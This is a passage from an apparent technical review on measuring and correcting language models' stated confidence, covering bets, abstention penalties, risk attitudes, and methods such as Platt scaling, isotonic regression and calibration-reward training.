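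The prompt may explain part of the mismatch. It told the model to form its own estimate before betting, and by then the model had seen the market price, which was missing when it stated its belief. Moving partway toward the price shouldn't change which side looks better, but a model that thinks again about the question may arrive at quite a different estimate. (The coin prompt also included a wrong example. For a belief of 15% and a market price of 25%, it gave a Kelly bet of $13.30 on No, when the right amount is $40. This affects amounts more than sides.)

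These rates are probably a poor guide to current models. All seven models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and in the strongest models of 2026 a single belief predicted both reports and bets well. Still, good calibration doesn't guarantee consistent bets. Across all of Pal and colleagues' experiments, which also covered searching for answers and defending them against a user, a model's consistency correlated on average 0.51 with its performance and only 0.17 with its calibration. Both figures are rough because they come from seven models. Researchers should therefore test each model on a coin first and then check that its bets usually fall on the side its reports favor.

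### Whether models have a stable attitude to risk

Subtracting a margin works only if the model is as cautious in the lottery as in the bet. Three studies from 2026 tested whether models have a stable attitude to risk, and their results differed.

In the most favorable study, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026), six models and 100 people did three tasks: steering a drone through hidden winds, deciding how urgently a patient needed care, and dividing money among investments. In each task, the model rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-step scale from cautious to aggressive. They compared how boldly the models acted at the same rated danger. Five models kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious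 in the other two.

Correcting a model's probabilities requires knowing how cautious it is, which a stable ranking of models by caution doesn't show. Two models can both become much more cautious from one task to the next and still keep their ranking. How strongly decisions depended on the danger ratings also changed from task to task. The measure takes the danger rating as the model's belief, so a model that exaggerates danger in its ratings but acts sensibly looks bold.

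Mikaelson and colleagues measured the amount directly. In their basic test, 15 OpenAI models from five generations chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, repeating each choice 50 times. Among the full-size models, the sure amount at which a model switched from the gamble rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure is as close to risk-neutral as a test with whole-token amounts can show. Newer models also gave steadier answers when the researchers changed the wording, order or answer format.

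Reversing the order of the options moved Claude Opus 5's switch point by 0.95 tokens, and showing all the sure amounts together instead of separately moved it by 1.46 tokens. Neither change affected three other new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6.

A model that behaves consistently in one lottery may still have a different margin in others. When the lottery paid dollars instead of tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for a gamble worth $10 on average, but gave up about 8% of the average payoff to avoid risk when the gamble was worth $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 10% at $10 and 24% at $10 million. Some models were also more cautious when playing for someone else. Kimi K3 switched to the sure payment at 9.60 tokens when playing for itself and at 7.76 when playing for a person.

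Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, ran eight tests on 54 models. Two were personality surveys about risk, two were sets of lotteries, and four used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to change careers, to measure how risky the models' advice was or which advice they preferred. They kept the 29 models that were capable and consistent enough to give meaningful scores. Fourteen of the 29 scored exactly as a model that maximizes its average payoff would in lotteries with a $10 prize, and the researchers found that models often treated these choices as math problems. In lotteries with prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion, all 29 were cautious, though to very different degrees. On average, Grok 4.3 gave up 5% of the average payoff to avoid risk and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 51%.

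Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, whose margins depend heavily on the question. The table shows how much of the average payoff each model gave up to avoid a gamble.

| Gamble | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens on average, for the model itself | None detectable | 9% |
| 10 tokens on average, for a person | None detectable | 20% |
| $10 on average, at least half of it guaranteed | None | About 5% |
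| $10 million on average, at least half of it guaranteed | About 8% | About 15% |
| Large prize or nothing, as advice to a user | 39% | 43% |

The last two rows differ in more than prize size. Mikaelson and colleagues guaranteed half the average payoff and stated that average in the prompt, which makes it easy to choose by calculation. Fish and colleagues did not state the average, and a losing gamble paid nothing. Two of their five large lotteries also offered only a 1% chance of winning, and even a bold adviser might recommend the sure money at those odds.

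Fish and colleagues also found that the surveys predicted how risky a model's advice was, but lottery scores didn't. This suggests that lottery scores don't measure a general willingness to take risks. Lotteries could still be used for the margin, because betting on an answer is much more like a lottery than giving career advice is.

### What calculation does to a bet

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they increasingly calculate each option's average payoff and choose the option with the larger one. Early models were closer to risk-neutral when the prompt let them reason first or showed them all the options together, both of which make the calculation easier. Most older models could also calculate the average, but the story around a gamble more often led them to choose against it. The share of answers that ignored the story altogether rose from 35% for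 GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

This makes the margin easier to measure but may make the bets less useful, because a model that calculates before betting on its own answer may well use the same 90% it would state when asked. Its bets would then contain the same exaggeration. Its risk-neutral behavior in lotteries shows only that it bets according to its probability, which could still be wrong.

Researchers could forbid written reasoning, but that makes the model's choices less reliable. Sun, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the best decision. It reliably chose correctly with medium reasoning, but only 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning. Researchers therefore need to repeat bets made without reasoning more times, and to take the margin from lotteries the model also answered without reasoning.

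### How an unstable margin biases the belief

An error in the margin passes straight into the inferred belief. In log-odds,

inferred belief − actual belief = margin in the lottery − margin in the bet

Kimi K3's choices show how large this error can be. If its gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, as in the basic test, its switch points correspond to break-even probabilities of 48% when playing for itself and about 39% when playing for a person. The known chance of winning was 50% in both cases, so it gambled only when the odds of winning were at least about 1.08 times the break-even odds for itself and 1.58 times for a person.

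Suppose a model believes a claim is 75% likely to be true. If researchers offer it bets on behalf of a user but use the margin measured from lotteries it played for itself, they would infer a belief of about 67%. If they offer it bets for itself but use the margin from lotteries it played for a user, they would infer 81%.

| Margin measured on lotteries for | Bets made for | Actual belief | Inferred belief |
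|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | Itself | 75% | 75% |
| Itself | A person | 75% | 67% |
| A person | Itself | 75% | 81% |

The error is about a third of the distance, in log-odds, between the stated 90% and the actual 75%. Asking more questions won't average it out, because the error pushes every inferred belief in the same direction. If the margin also grows with the stakes, the error will vary with them, and anyone fitting a correction to questions with different stakes may mistake a change in caution for a change in how the model reports its beliefs.

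The lottery should therefore match the bet in everything except the source of the uncertainty. If the model can risk 100 to receive 125 when its answer is right, it should also be able to risk 100 to receive 125 when a red ball is drawn from an urn, with the same wording and the same person receiving the money. Researchers can also let the model choose directly between the two bets, as in the earlier choice between $100 if a patient is sick and a known chance of $100, so that they don't have to estimate the margin separately.

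## Measuring the profile from abstention

Researchers can also deduct points for wrong answers and let the model decline to answer. In theory, this reveals the model's confidence in its answer just as a bet does. In most experiments so far, though, the size of the penalty has had little effect on whether models answer, and one line in the prompt can have a much larger effect.

### The abstention threshold

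Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and declining earns 0. A model that believes its answer is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points from answering. This is at least zero when

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{L}{1+L}$$

so the model should answer at *L* = 4 only if its belief is at least 80%, and at *L* = 9 only if it is at least 90%. Answering is a bet that risks *L* points to win one.

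Researchers write the same rule in several ways. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) describes a proposal by Kalai and others to state the penalty openly when testing language models, and to set it at *t*/(1 − *t*) for a chosen threshold *t*. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer at a threshold of 85% earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85. Dividing both by 0.15 gives 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of 5.67 for a wrong one, the same penalty the formula gives at 85%.

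Asking the same question at several penalties narrows down the model's belief, just as offering a bet at several prices does. The table shows what a model that states 90% would do if it believed 75%, if it believed 90%, and if it ignored the penalty.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even probability | 50% | 75% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Believes 75% | Answers | Answers | Declines | Declines | Declines |
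| Believes 90% | Answers | Answers | Answers | Answers | Declines |
| Ignores the penalty | Answers | Answers | Answers | Answers | Answers |

The bottom row would look the same if the model were certain. We therefore learn nothing about a model's belief when it answers at every penalty or always declines.

As with bets, researchers need to know the model's margin. Training to be helpful may make a model too eager to answer, and a lottery over money wouldn't show this, so a better control is a guess with a known chance of success. If an urn holds 75 red balls in 100, the answer "red" is right 75% of the time, and a model that follows the rule should answer "red" as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is no more than 3.

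### Models that answer at any penalty

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a setup they call RiskEval to test whether models respond to the penalty for a wrong answer. Ten models answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The prompt listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and the reply "ABSTAIN", then asked for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence. Penalties ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, which puts the break-even probability between 9% and 99%.

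Neither the share of questions the models declined nor the confidence they stated changed much as the penalty rose. The researchers then calculated how the models would have scored under a rule of answering only when the stated confidence was at least *L*/(1 + *L*). The table shows average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for six of the models at penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided the scores by 1 + *L* to make different penalties comparable.

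| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3 Next, thinking | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule raised the score of all ten models, so their stated confidence was a better guide than their decisions. But all ten still ended below zero, the score for declining everything, which shows that their stated confidence was also much too high.

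A behavioral correction would have made these reports worse. GPT-4.1 mini stated an average confidence of 91% but, judging by its calibration error, got about 7% of its answers right. It answered nearly everything at a penalty of 100, as if it were at least 99% confident. A correction based on this behavior would have raised the 91% to 99%.

The one exception was GPT-5 nano on school mathematics, where it stated an average probability of 81% but was right about 97% of the time. The rule made it decline answers that were mostly right, and its score over all penalties fell slightly, from 0.434 to 0.425. Moving its stated probabilities toward its behavior would have helped here, but only because the questions were easy, and always answering looks like good judgment when a model gets nearly every question right.

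Wang and colleagues point out that a model's real belief might fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does. If so, most of these models' beliefs on the hardest test were even further from the truth than their stated confidence, and recovering those beliefs would not help someone who wants calibrated probabilities.

Researchers can guard against this by first checking that a model declines more questions as the penalty rises. If it doesn't, they have no abstention profile to use and should leave its stated probabilities unchanged.

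### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

A model can ignore the penalty and still decline the right questions, for example by always declining the 20% it is least sure about. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied which questions models decline and whether confidence is the cause. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and told the models to reply with just a number.

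In phase 1, the models had to pick an option, and the researchers recorded two kinds of confidence. Token-based confidence is the probability the model gives to the option number it picks, rescaled to match its accuracy on 1,000 other questions. For verbal confidence, the researchers showed the model its own answer in a separate prompt and asked it to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

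Phase 2 repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though every question had one. The models mostly declined questions on which they had reported low confidence in phase 1. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

In Phase 3, the researchers manipulated confidence directly, in Gemma only. They took the average difference in the model's internal activations between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, and added it to or subtracted it from the activations while the model worked on new questions. Gemma abstained on 7.0% of questions under the strongest push toward confidence and on 66.5% under the strongest push away from it, compared with about 28% without a push. In a statistical breakdown, changed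 confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and a changed rule for acting on confidence accounted for 26%.

This is the best evidence that low confidence causes abstention rather than just accompanying it. But the researchers chose the high- and low-confidence questions by how far the model's confidence in its best answer exceeded its confidence in the abstain option. The direction they found may therefore partly represent a preference for answering over abstaining. If so, pushing along it would change how often the model abstained, whatever the model believed about its answer.

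In phase 4, the prompt included a threshold between 0% and 100% and an instruction to abstain if the model's confidence was lower. The table compares phases 2 and 4.

| Model | Abstained in phase 2 | Confidence at which it abstained half the time in phase 2 | Stated threshold at which it abstained half the time in phase 4, when 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 76% |
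| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 67.5% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 54% |

A model that followed the instruction would have 80% in the last column. GPT-4o was far too cautious. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that it abstained on 47% of the questions even at a threshold of 10%. With four options, its best guess should always have at least a 25% chance of being right, so it should have answered all of them. (The last column applies to questions so hard that GPT-4o never gets them right. For a question of average difficulty, the fitted formula gives about 96% for DeepSeek and 62% for Gemma, so DeepSeek was somewhat too bold.)

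The phase 2 thresholds can't serve as margins because the phase 2 prompt set no payoffs, so there was no break-even probability. The thresholds also depend on known answers, which the researchers used to rescale the token-based confidence.

For all four models in both phases, verbal and token-based confidence each helped predict which questions a model declined, even after the researchers accounted for the other. The two measures were only moderately correlated (0.32 to 0.43), and verbal confidence predicted accuracy less well. Verbal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 53% to 60% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 63% to 75% for token-based confidence.

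So abstention follows the confidence these models express, as a behavioral correction requires. But it also depends on information that the expressed confidence leaves out, which a correction can't restore. The single hidden belief that was enough for Smolin and Wilder's strongest models may not be enough for older models answering without written reasoning.

### One line in the prompt

Moon's own experiments show how easily a researcher can mistake a model's response to wording for a belief. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and several larger models. Moon told each model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a threshold, and that abstaining would earn a score equal to that threshold. At 75%, for example, abstaining earned 0.75 points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, which again makes 75% the break-even probability. Some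 prompts had an extra line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

| Share of questions declined | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12, without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of 12, with the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Tulu 3 8B, without the line | 2% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| Tulu 3 8B, with the line | 23% | 82% | 76% | 78% |

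At the 75% threshold, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point with the line and lowered it by 5.5 points without it.

A profile built from these decisions would be useless. Without the line, Tulu 3 answered 97% of the questions at the 90% threshold, which would imply at least 90% confidence in nearly all its answers. With the line, it declined 82% of the same questions at the 50% threshold, which would imply less than 50% confidence in most of its answers.

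Some decisions weren't consistent with any fixed belief. A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold should also decline it at 90%, but without the extra line the models broke this rule on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, depending on the version. Researchers can run this check on questions whose answers they don't know. But they need to decide what counts as declining, because the models often declined without saying so in the first sentence. A program that checked only the first sentence missed nearly every abstention by three of the four model families.

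Perhaps the models couldn't judge their own accuracy. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the chance that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. (A model that responds gradually scores well below 1 even if its thresholds are right.) Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two judged their own answers in the prompt with the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. A control that states the chance of being correct can therefore make a model look more responsive than it is on real questions.

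Training helped in part. After Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on examples with four different thresholds, the model answered 64%, 27% and 5% of questions at thresholds of 30%, 50% and 75%. But when asked to reply in a few words, it went back to answering 93% of the questions.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because their findings can all be true of the same model. Kumaran and colleagues show mainly that models decline the questions they are less sure of. Wang and colleagues, and Moon, show that models hardly adjust to the penalty or threshold. A correction only works if the model does adjust, because it infers the model's probability from the penalty at which the model stops answering.

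The results on adjustment conflict, since all four of Kumaran and colleagues' models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Part of the reason is that Kumaran and colleagues made abstention one of five numbered options, whereas the RiskEval prompt mentioned it in the scoring rule and then asked for the model's best answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also tried telling models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, and almost nothing changed.

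The RiskEval prompt also left the model to work out that a penalty of 9 points means a threshold of 90%. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold and told the model to estimate its confidence and compare it with the threshold. Moon stated the threshold too, but tested mostly very small models, which may not be able to make the comparison.

Kumaran and colleagues also selected models and prompts that produced abstention. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions in phase 2. The original phase 4 prompt had little effect on Gemma, so they had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Their results show that confidence can govern abstention under a suitable prompt, but not that it usually does.

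More capable models probably respond better. Moon cites a study by Kalai and others in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. The strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested followed stated break-even probabilities closely when deciding about patients and other outside cases. RiskEval used mostly small or fast models. None of the three abstention studies included a flagship model from 2026, so someone would need to repeat them before using abstention to correct a current model.

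### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) had twenty models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 524 questions in six domains, such as learning, attention and social reasoning. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep it or abstain by withdrawing it, and whether to bet that it was correct. Neither choice had stakes, so there is no break-even probability from which to infer how strongly a model believed its answer. The results can still show whether a model withdraws wrong answers more often than right ones. Cacioli's measure of this is the withdraw delta, the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones.

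Cacioli describes three profiles. Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers in five domains, although almost all of them were right. Eight models were selective, with an average withdraw delta of at least 15 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, at 39 points.

For 12 of the 20 models, the profile changed with the domain. If that is a real effect, a correction measured in one domain may be wrong in another. But some of the largest changes rest on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdraw delta was 8 points in learning and 93 in executive function, which included questions such as which of two numbers is larger. Its published accuracy implies that it got two of the 88 executive function questions wrong. It withdrew both wrong answers (100%) and six of its 86 right ones (7%), a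 difference of 93 points. GLM-5 went from 0 points in one domain to 59 in another, where it made five errors and withdrew three of them.

The sixth domain did have payoffs. Before answering, a model could choose to answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint and earn half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 98.6% of these questions directly. Cacioli takes this as a sign that it notices its errors afterwards but doesn't plan for them, but the payoffs suggest a simpler explanation. A right answer after a hint earns only half credit, so even a hint that guarantees one raises the expected score only if the model believes its chance of answering correctly without it is below 50%. Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit and rarely had a reason to ask.

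### Checking for invalid response patterns

Personality tests used in clinics often include scales that detect people who answer every question the same way or exaggerate their symptoms. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, adapted this idea to the battery's data. Six indices measure how often a model

- keeps wrong answers
- bets on wrong answers
- withdraws right answers
- withdraws answers to questions on which at least 85% of models kept theirs
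- withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones
- gives the same response regardless of the question.

Four models failed: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 1B and the reasoning version of Qwen 80B. Two others, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 12B, had values high enough that Cacioli advises caution. Among the 16 models that didn't fail, the correlation between keeping an answer and being right averaged only 0.18.

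Researchers shouldn't rely on one kind of choice, as DeepSeek R1's results show. In a published table of 248 answers with both betting and withdrawal decisions, it bet on every answer, including 171 that it withdrew. Its profile would show complete confidence if based on its bets but almost none if based on its withdrawals.

A profile can pass the check without being informative. Cacioli simulated a model that keeps 80% of its answers at random, and it passed. So did three of the Gemini models that kept nearly everything. Comparing a model's choices with the right answers exposes the random one, but this requires known outcomes, which a behavioral correction is meant to work without.

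Each model also saw every question only once, and Cacioli acknowledges that some of the changes between domains may be measurement noise. Moving the cutoffs between profiles by five percentage points reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models. Asking the same models the same questions again would show how much of a profile is stable, and adding harder questions would provide enough wrong answers to compare domains.

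## Building the correction and comparing it with one fitted to outcomes

Researchers can turn a behavioral profile into a correction by fitting a line from the probabilities a model states to the beliefs its bets imply. Platt scaling fits the same kind of line to known outcomes instead. We can therefore compare the two corrections on the same questions to see how many known outcomes it takes before the bets are no longer worth measuring.

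### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Researchers ask a model for probabilities on practice questions and, in separate conversations, offer it bets on the same questions. Where the model states 90%, it accepts bets with break-even probabilities up to 80%. Where it states 60%, it accepts them up to 52%. On lotteries with known odds, it accepts a bet only when the odds of winning are at least about 1.28 times the break-even odds, a margin of 0.25 in log-odds. Adding this margin to the log-odds of each limit, 80% and 52%, gives the implied belief.

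| States | Log-odds | Accepts bets up to | Log-odds | With margin added | Implied belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.197 | 80% | 1.386 | 1.636 | 84% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 52% | 0.080 | 0.330 | 58% |

The line through these two points has a slope of (1.636 − 0.330)/(2.197 − 0.405), or 0.73, and an intercept of 0.03. A stated probability *p* becomes a corrected probability *q*:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} \;=\; 0.73\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.03$$

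When the model states 95% on a new question without being offered a bet, the correction lowers its log-odds from 2.94 to 2.18, a probability of about 90%.

Suppose that 82% of the events to which this model gives 95% come true. The correction lowers the 95% to 90%, which closes 5 of the 13 points between the stated probability and the frequency, or about 40% of the gap. The other 8 points are an error in the model's beliefs, which bets can't reveal. Because the Brier score squares the gap, its avoidable part falls by about 62%, from 0.0169 to 0.0064.

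If the margin is the same at every probability, an error in it changes only the intercept. If the model required no margin to bet on these questions, the slope would still be 0.73, but the intercept would be −0.22 and a stated 95% would become 87%. The slope is therefore more reliable than the intercept, but it is also wrong if the margin increases with the probability.

Two points always lie on a line, so researchers would need several more to learn whether the relation is straight. They would also need some above 90%, because correcting a stated 95% with only these two points means extending the line beyond the data. If the points don't fall on a line, researchers can connect them and read corrections off the resulting curve, as Sonnemans and Offerman did with people.

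The same stated 90% can come from different beliefs, and users need the average belief behind it. Researchers should therefore regress the beliefs implied by betting and abstention on the stated probabilities. Regressing the stated probabilities on the beliefs and inverting the line would correct overconfidence too little, because it ignores random variation in the stated probabilities. The average will apply to new questions only if the questions used to fit the correction have a similar mix of easy and hard cases.

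### Fitting the line to outcomes

Platt scaling replaces the 0.73 and 0.03 with two numbers *a* and *b* chosen to fit known outcomes. It minimizes

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i\log q_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-q_i)\,\big], \qquad \log\frac{q_i}{1-q_i} = a\,x_i + b$$

where *x* is the log-odds of the stated probability and *y* is the outcome (1 or 0). Setting the derivatives to zero gives two conditions:

$$\sum_i (q_i - y_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_i (q_i-y_i)\,x_i = 0$$

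The first makes the average corrected probability equal to the share of things that came true. The second keeps the remaining errors from trending up or down as the stated probability rises. The line from the bets need not meet either condition.

Temperature scaling is the simpler version with *b* fixed at zero, so it can only stretch or shrink probabilities around 50%. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, compared it with Platt scaling on eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and two multiple-choice tests, using 200 known answers per test. Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of grade-school science questions right, and its calibration error was 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030. Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it, so the lowest error it could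 reach here was 0.245, the difference between 50% and 25.5%. It ran into this limit in eight of the 22 combinations of model and test.

A line built from bets also has an intercept, but it would have improved Gemma's stated probabilities only if the model's bets had implied that most of its answers were wrong.

Isotonic regression fits the curve with the smallest squared error among all curves that never fall, so the curve need not be a straight line. The usual algorithm starts with the share of right answers at each stated probability. Wherever a higher probability has a lower share, it merges the two groups of answers. In this invented case, it merges the answers at 70% and 80%.

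| Stated probability | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 11 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Share right | 55% | 65% | 60% | 85% |
| After isotonic regression | 55% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 85% |

Isotonic regression produces a step function. *Pinocchio* (2026), which uses this method as a baseline for stated confidence, typically got 10 to 30 steps. It also kept the output between 1% and 99%, since a top group with no errors would otherwise get a corrected probability of 100%.

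Outcome-fitted corrections work well on questions like those they were fitted to. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applied isotonic regression to the stated confidence of three models on seven datasets. Calibration error fell in 19 of the 21 model-dataset combinations, in one case from 0.549 to 0.021. The other two already had errors below 0.015.

No correction method is always best. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted four corrections on half of each dataset and measured calibration error on the other half. The table includes histogram binning, which sorts stated probabilities into bins and replaces each probability with the share of correct answers in its bin.

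| Model and questions | Stated | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA (facts) | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen (facts) | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU (exam questions) | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |

### What a rising correction can't change

A correction is strictly rising if a higher stated probability always gets a higher corrected one. Any straight line in log-odds with a positive slope has this property, whether it comes from bets or from outcomes. The line in the worked example turns 95%, 90% and 60% into 90%, 84% and 58%, which keeps their order. Any cutoff on the corrected numbers therefore selects the same statements as some cutoff on the stated numbers. Shen proves that a strictly rising correction doesn't change any measure that depends only on the ranking.

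This kind of correction can't add knowledge. It keeps the answers in the same order of certainty, so someone who rechecks the ten least certain will recheck the same ten. It does help users who act only above a fixed probability. If the model states 95% and the correction lowers that to 90%, a user with a threshold of 92% will no longer act on the answer.

Good calibration can be of little use on its own, as Shen's models show. A right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one only 47% to 66% of the time, counting ties as half. Shen then looked for a confidence threshold above which each model could answer without human review, with a statistical guarantee of at most 20% errors. Only three of the 22 combinations had such a threshold, and none did when the limit was 10%.

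Isotonic regression fits a step function, so it can lose information by assigning the same probability to statements that the model had given different probabilities. In Shen's data, it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five.

A separate correction for each kind of question avoids the limit because it can change the order of statements from different groups. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) gives an example with Laya, a small model that picks from a list of options and computes a probability for each. Its confidence was 22 points too high on questions with 12 options and 5 points too low on questions with three to five. A single temperature for all questions raised the overall calibration error from 0.073 to 0.173, while a separate temperature for each group nearly halved the average error within groups.

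Khan and Misri also measured how many questions Laya could answer automatically with a target error rate of 10%. A single cutoff on the original confidences let it answer 6.9% of the questions, and a single cutoff after the separate corrections let it answer 46.3%. Separate cutoffs for each group, with no correction, let it answer 45.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from knowing which group a question belonged to. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise got better calibration by fitting Platt scaling separately to each group of similar code changes. A behavioral profile could also have a line for each kind of question, but this would require more bets.

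### A calibrator that reads the question

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, published in May 2026, presents the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, a language model with about a billion parameters. It reads the question as well as another model's stated forecast, and outputs a distribution over the probability of the event. In the simplest version, this is a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and its mean, α/(α+β), is the corrected forecast. The version used in the experiments mixes five beta distributions.

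Known outcomes can only train the calibrator to get the average right. Under a beta distribution, the event happens with probability α/(α+β), so the penalty for a given outcome depends only on that ratio. Parameters of 30 and 20 give the same 60% average and the same penalty as 3 and 2, although the second distribution is much wider. The researchers therefore also trained the calibrator to match human forecasts, using the spread of individual predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus and the range of prices over time on the prediction market Polymarket.

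They trained it on 7,824 questions and tested it on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The table shows Brier scores.

| Forecasting model | Stated | Platt | Isotonic | Calibrator, outcomes only | Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.128 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.135 |
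| Qwen3 32B | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.135 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.141 | 0.138 | 0.137 |

Simple corrections produced most of the improvement. For Claude Sonnet 4, Platt scaling and isotonic regression achieved about four fifths of it. The researchers applied Platt scaling to the raw probabilities, where 95% and 99% are almost the same number, so it might have done even better on log-odds.

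The calibrator improved the ranking, which Platt scaling can't do. With Claude's forecasts, an event that happened had a 74.2% chance of having a higher forecast than one that didn't, up from 72.3%. Part of the improvement probably comes from the calibrator's own forecasting, which the method mixes with the stated forecast. When the researchers removed the stated forecast from its input, the calibrator still had a Brier score of 0.140, close to the 0.136 it reached with Llama's forecasts in the same comparison.

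The average human forecast scored 0.061 on the same questions, so most of the gap between these models and the human average remains after every correction.

### Retraining the model

Retraining changes what the model writes, so it can improve the ranking as well as the level. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual right-or-wrong reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. For an answer with outcome *y* and stated confidence *q*, the reward is

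$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating *q* = *p*, which gives *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model couldn't always know the answer. For comparison, they used known outcomes to train a second large network to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right.

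| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Right answer ranked above wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 50% |
| Same model, confidence from a second network | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 66% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 69% |

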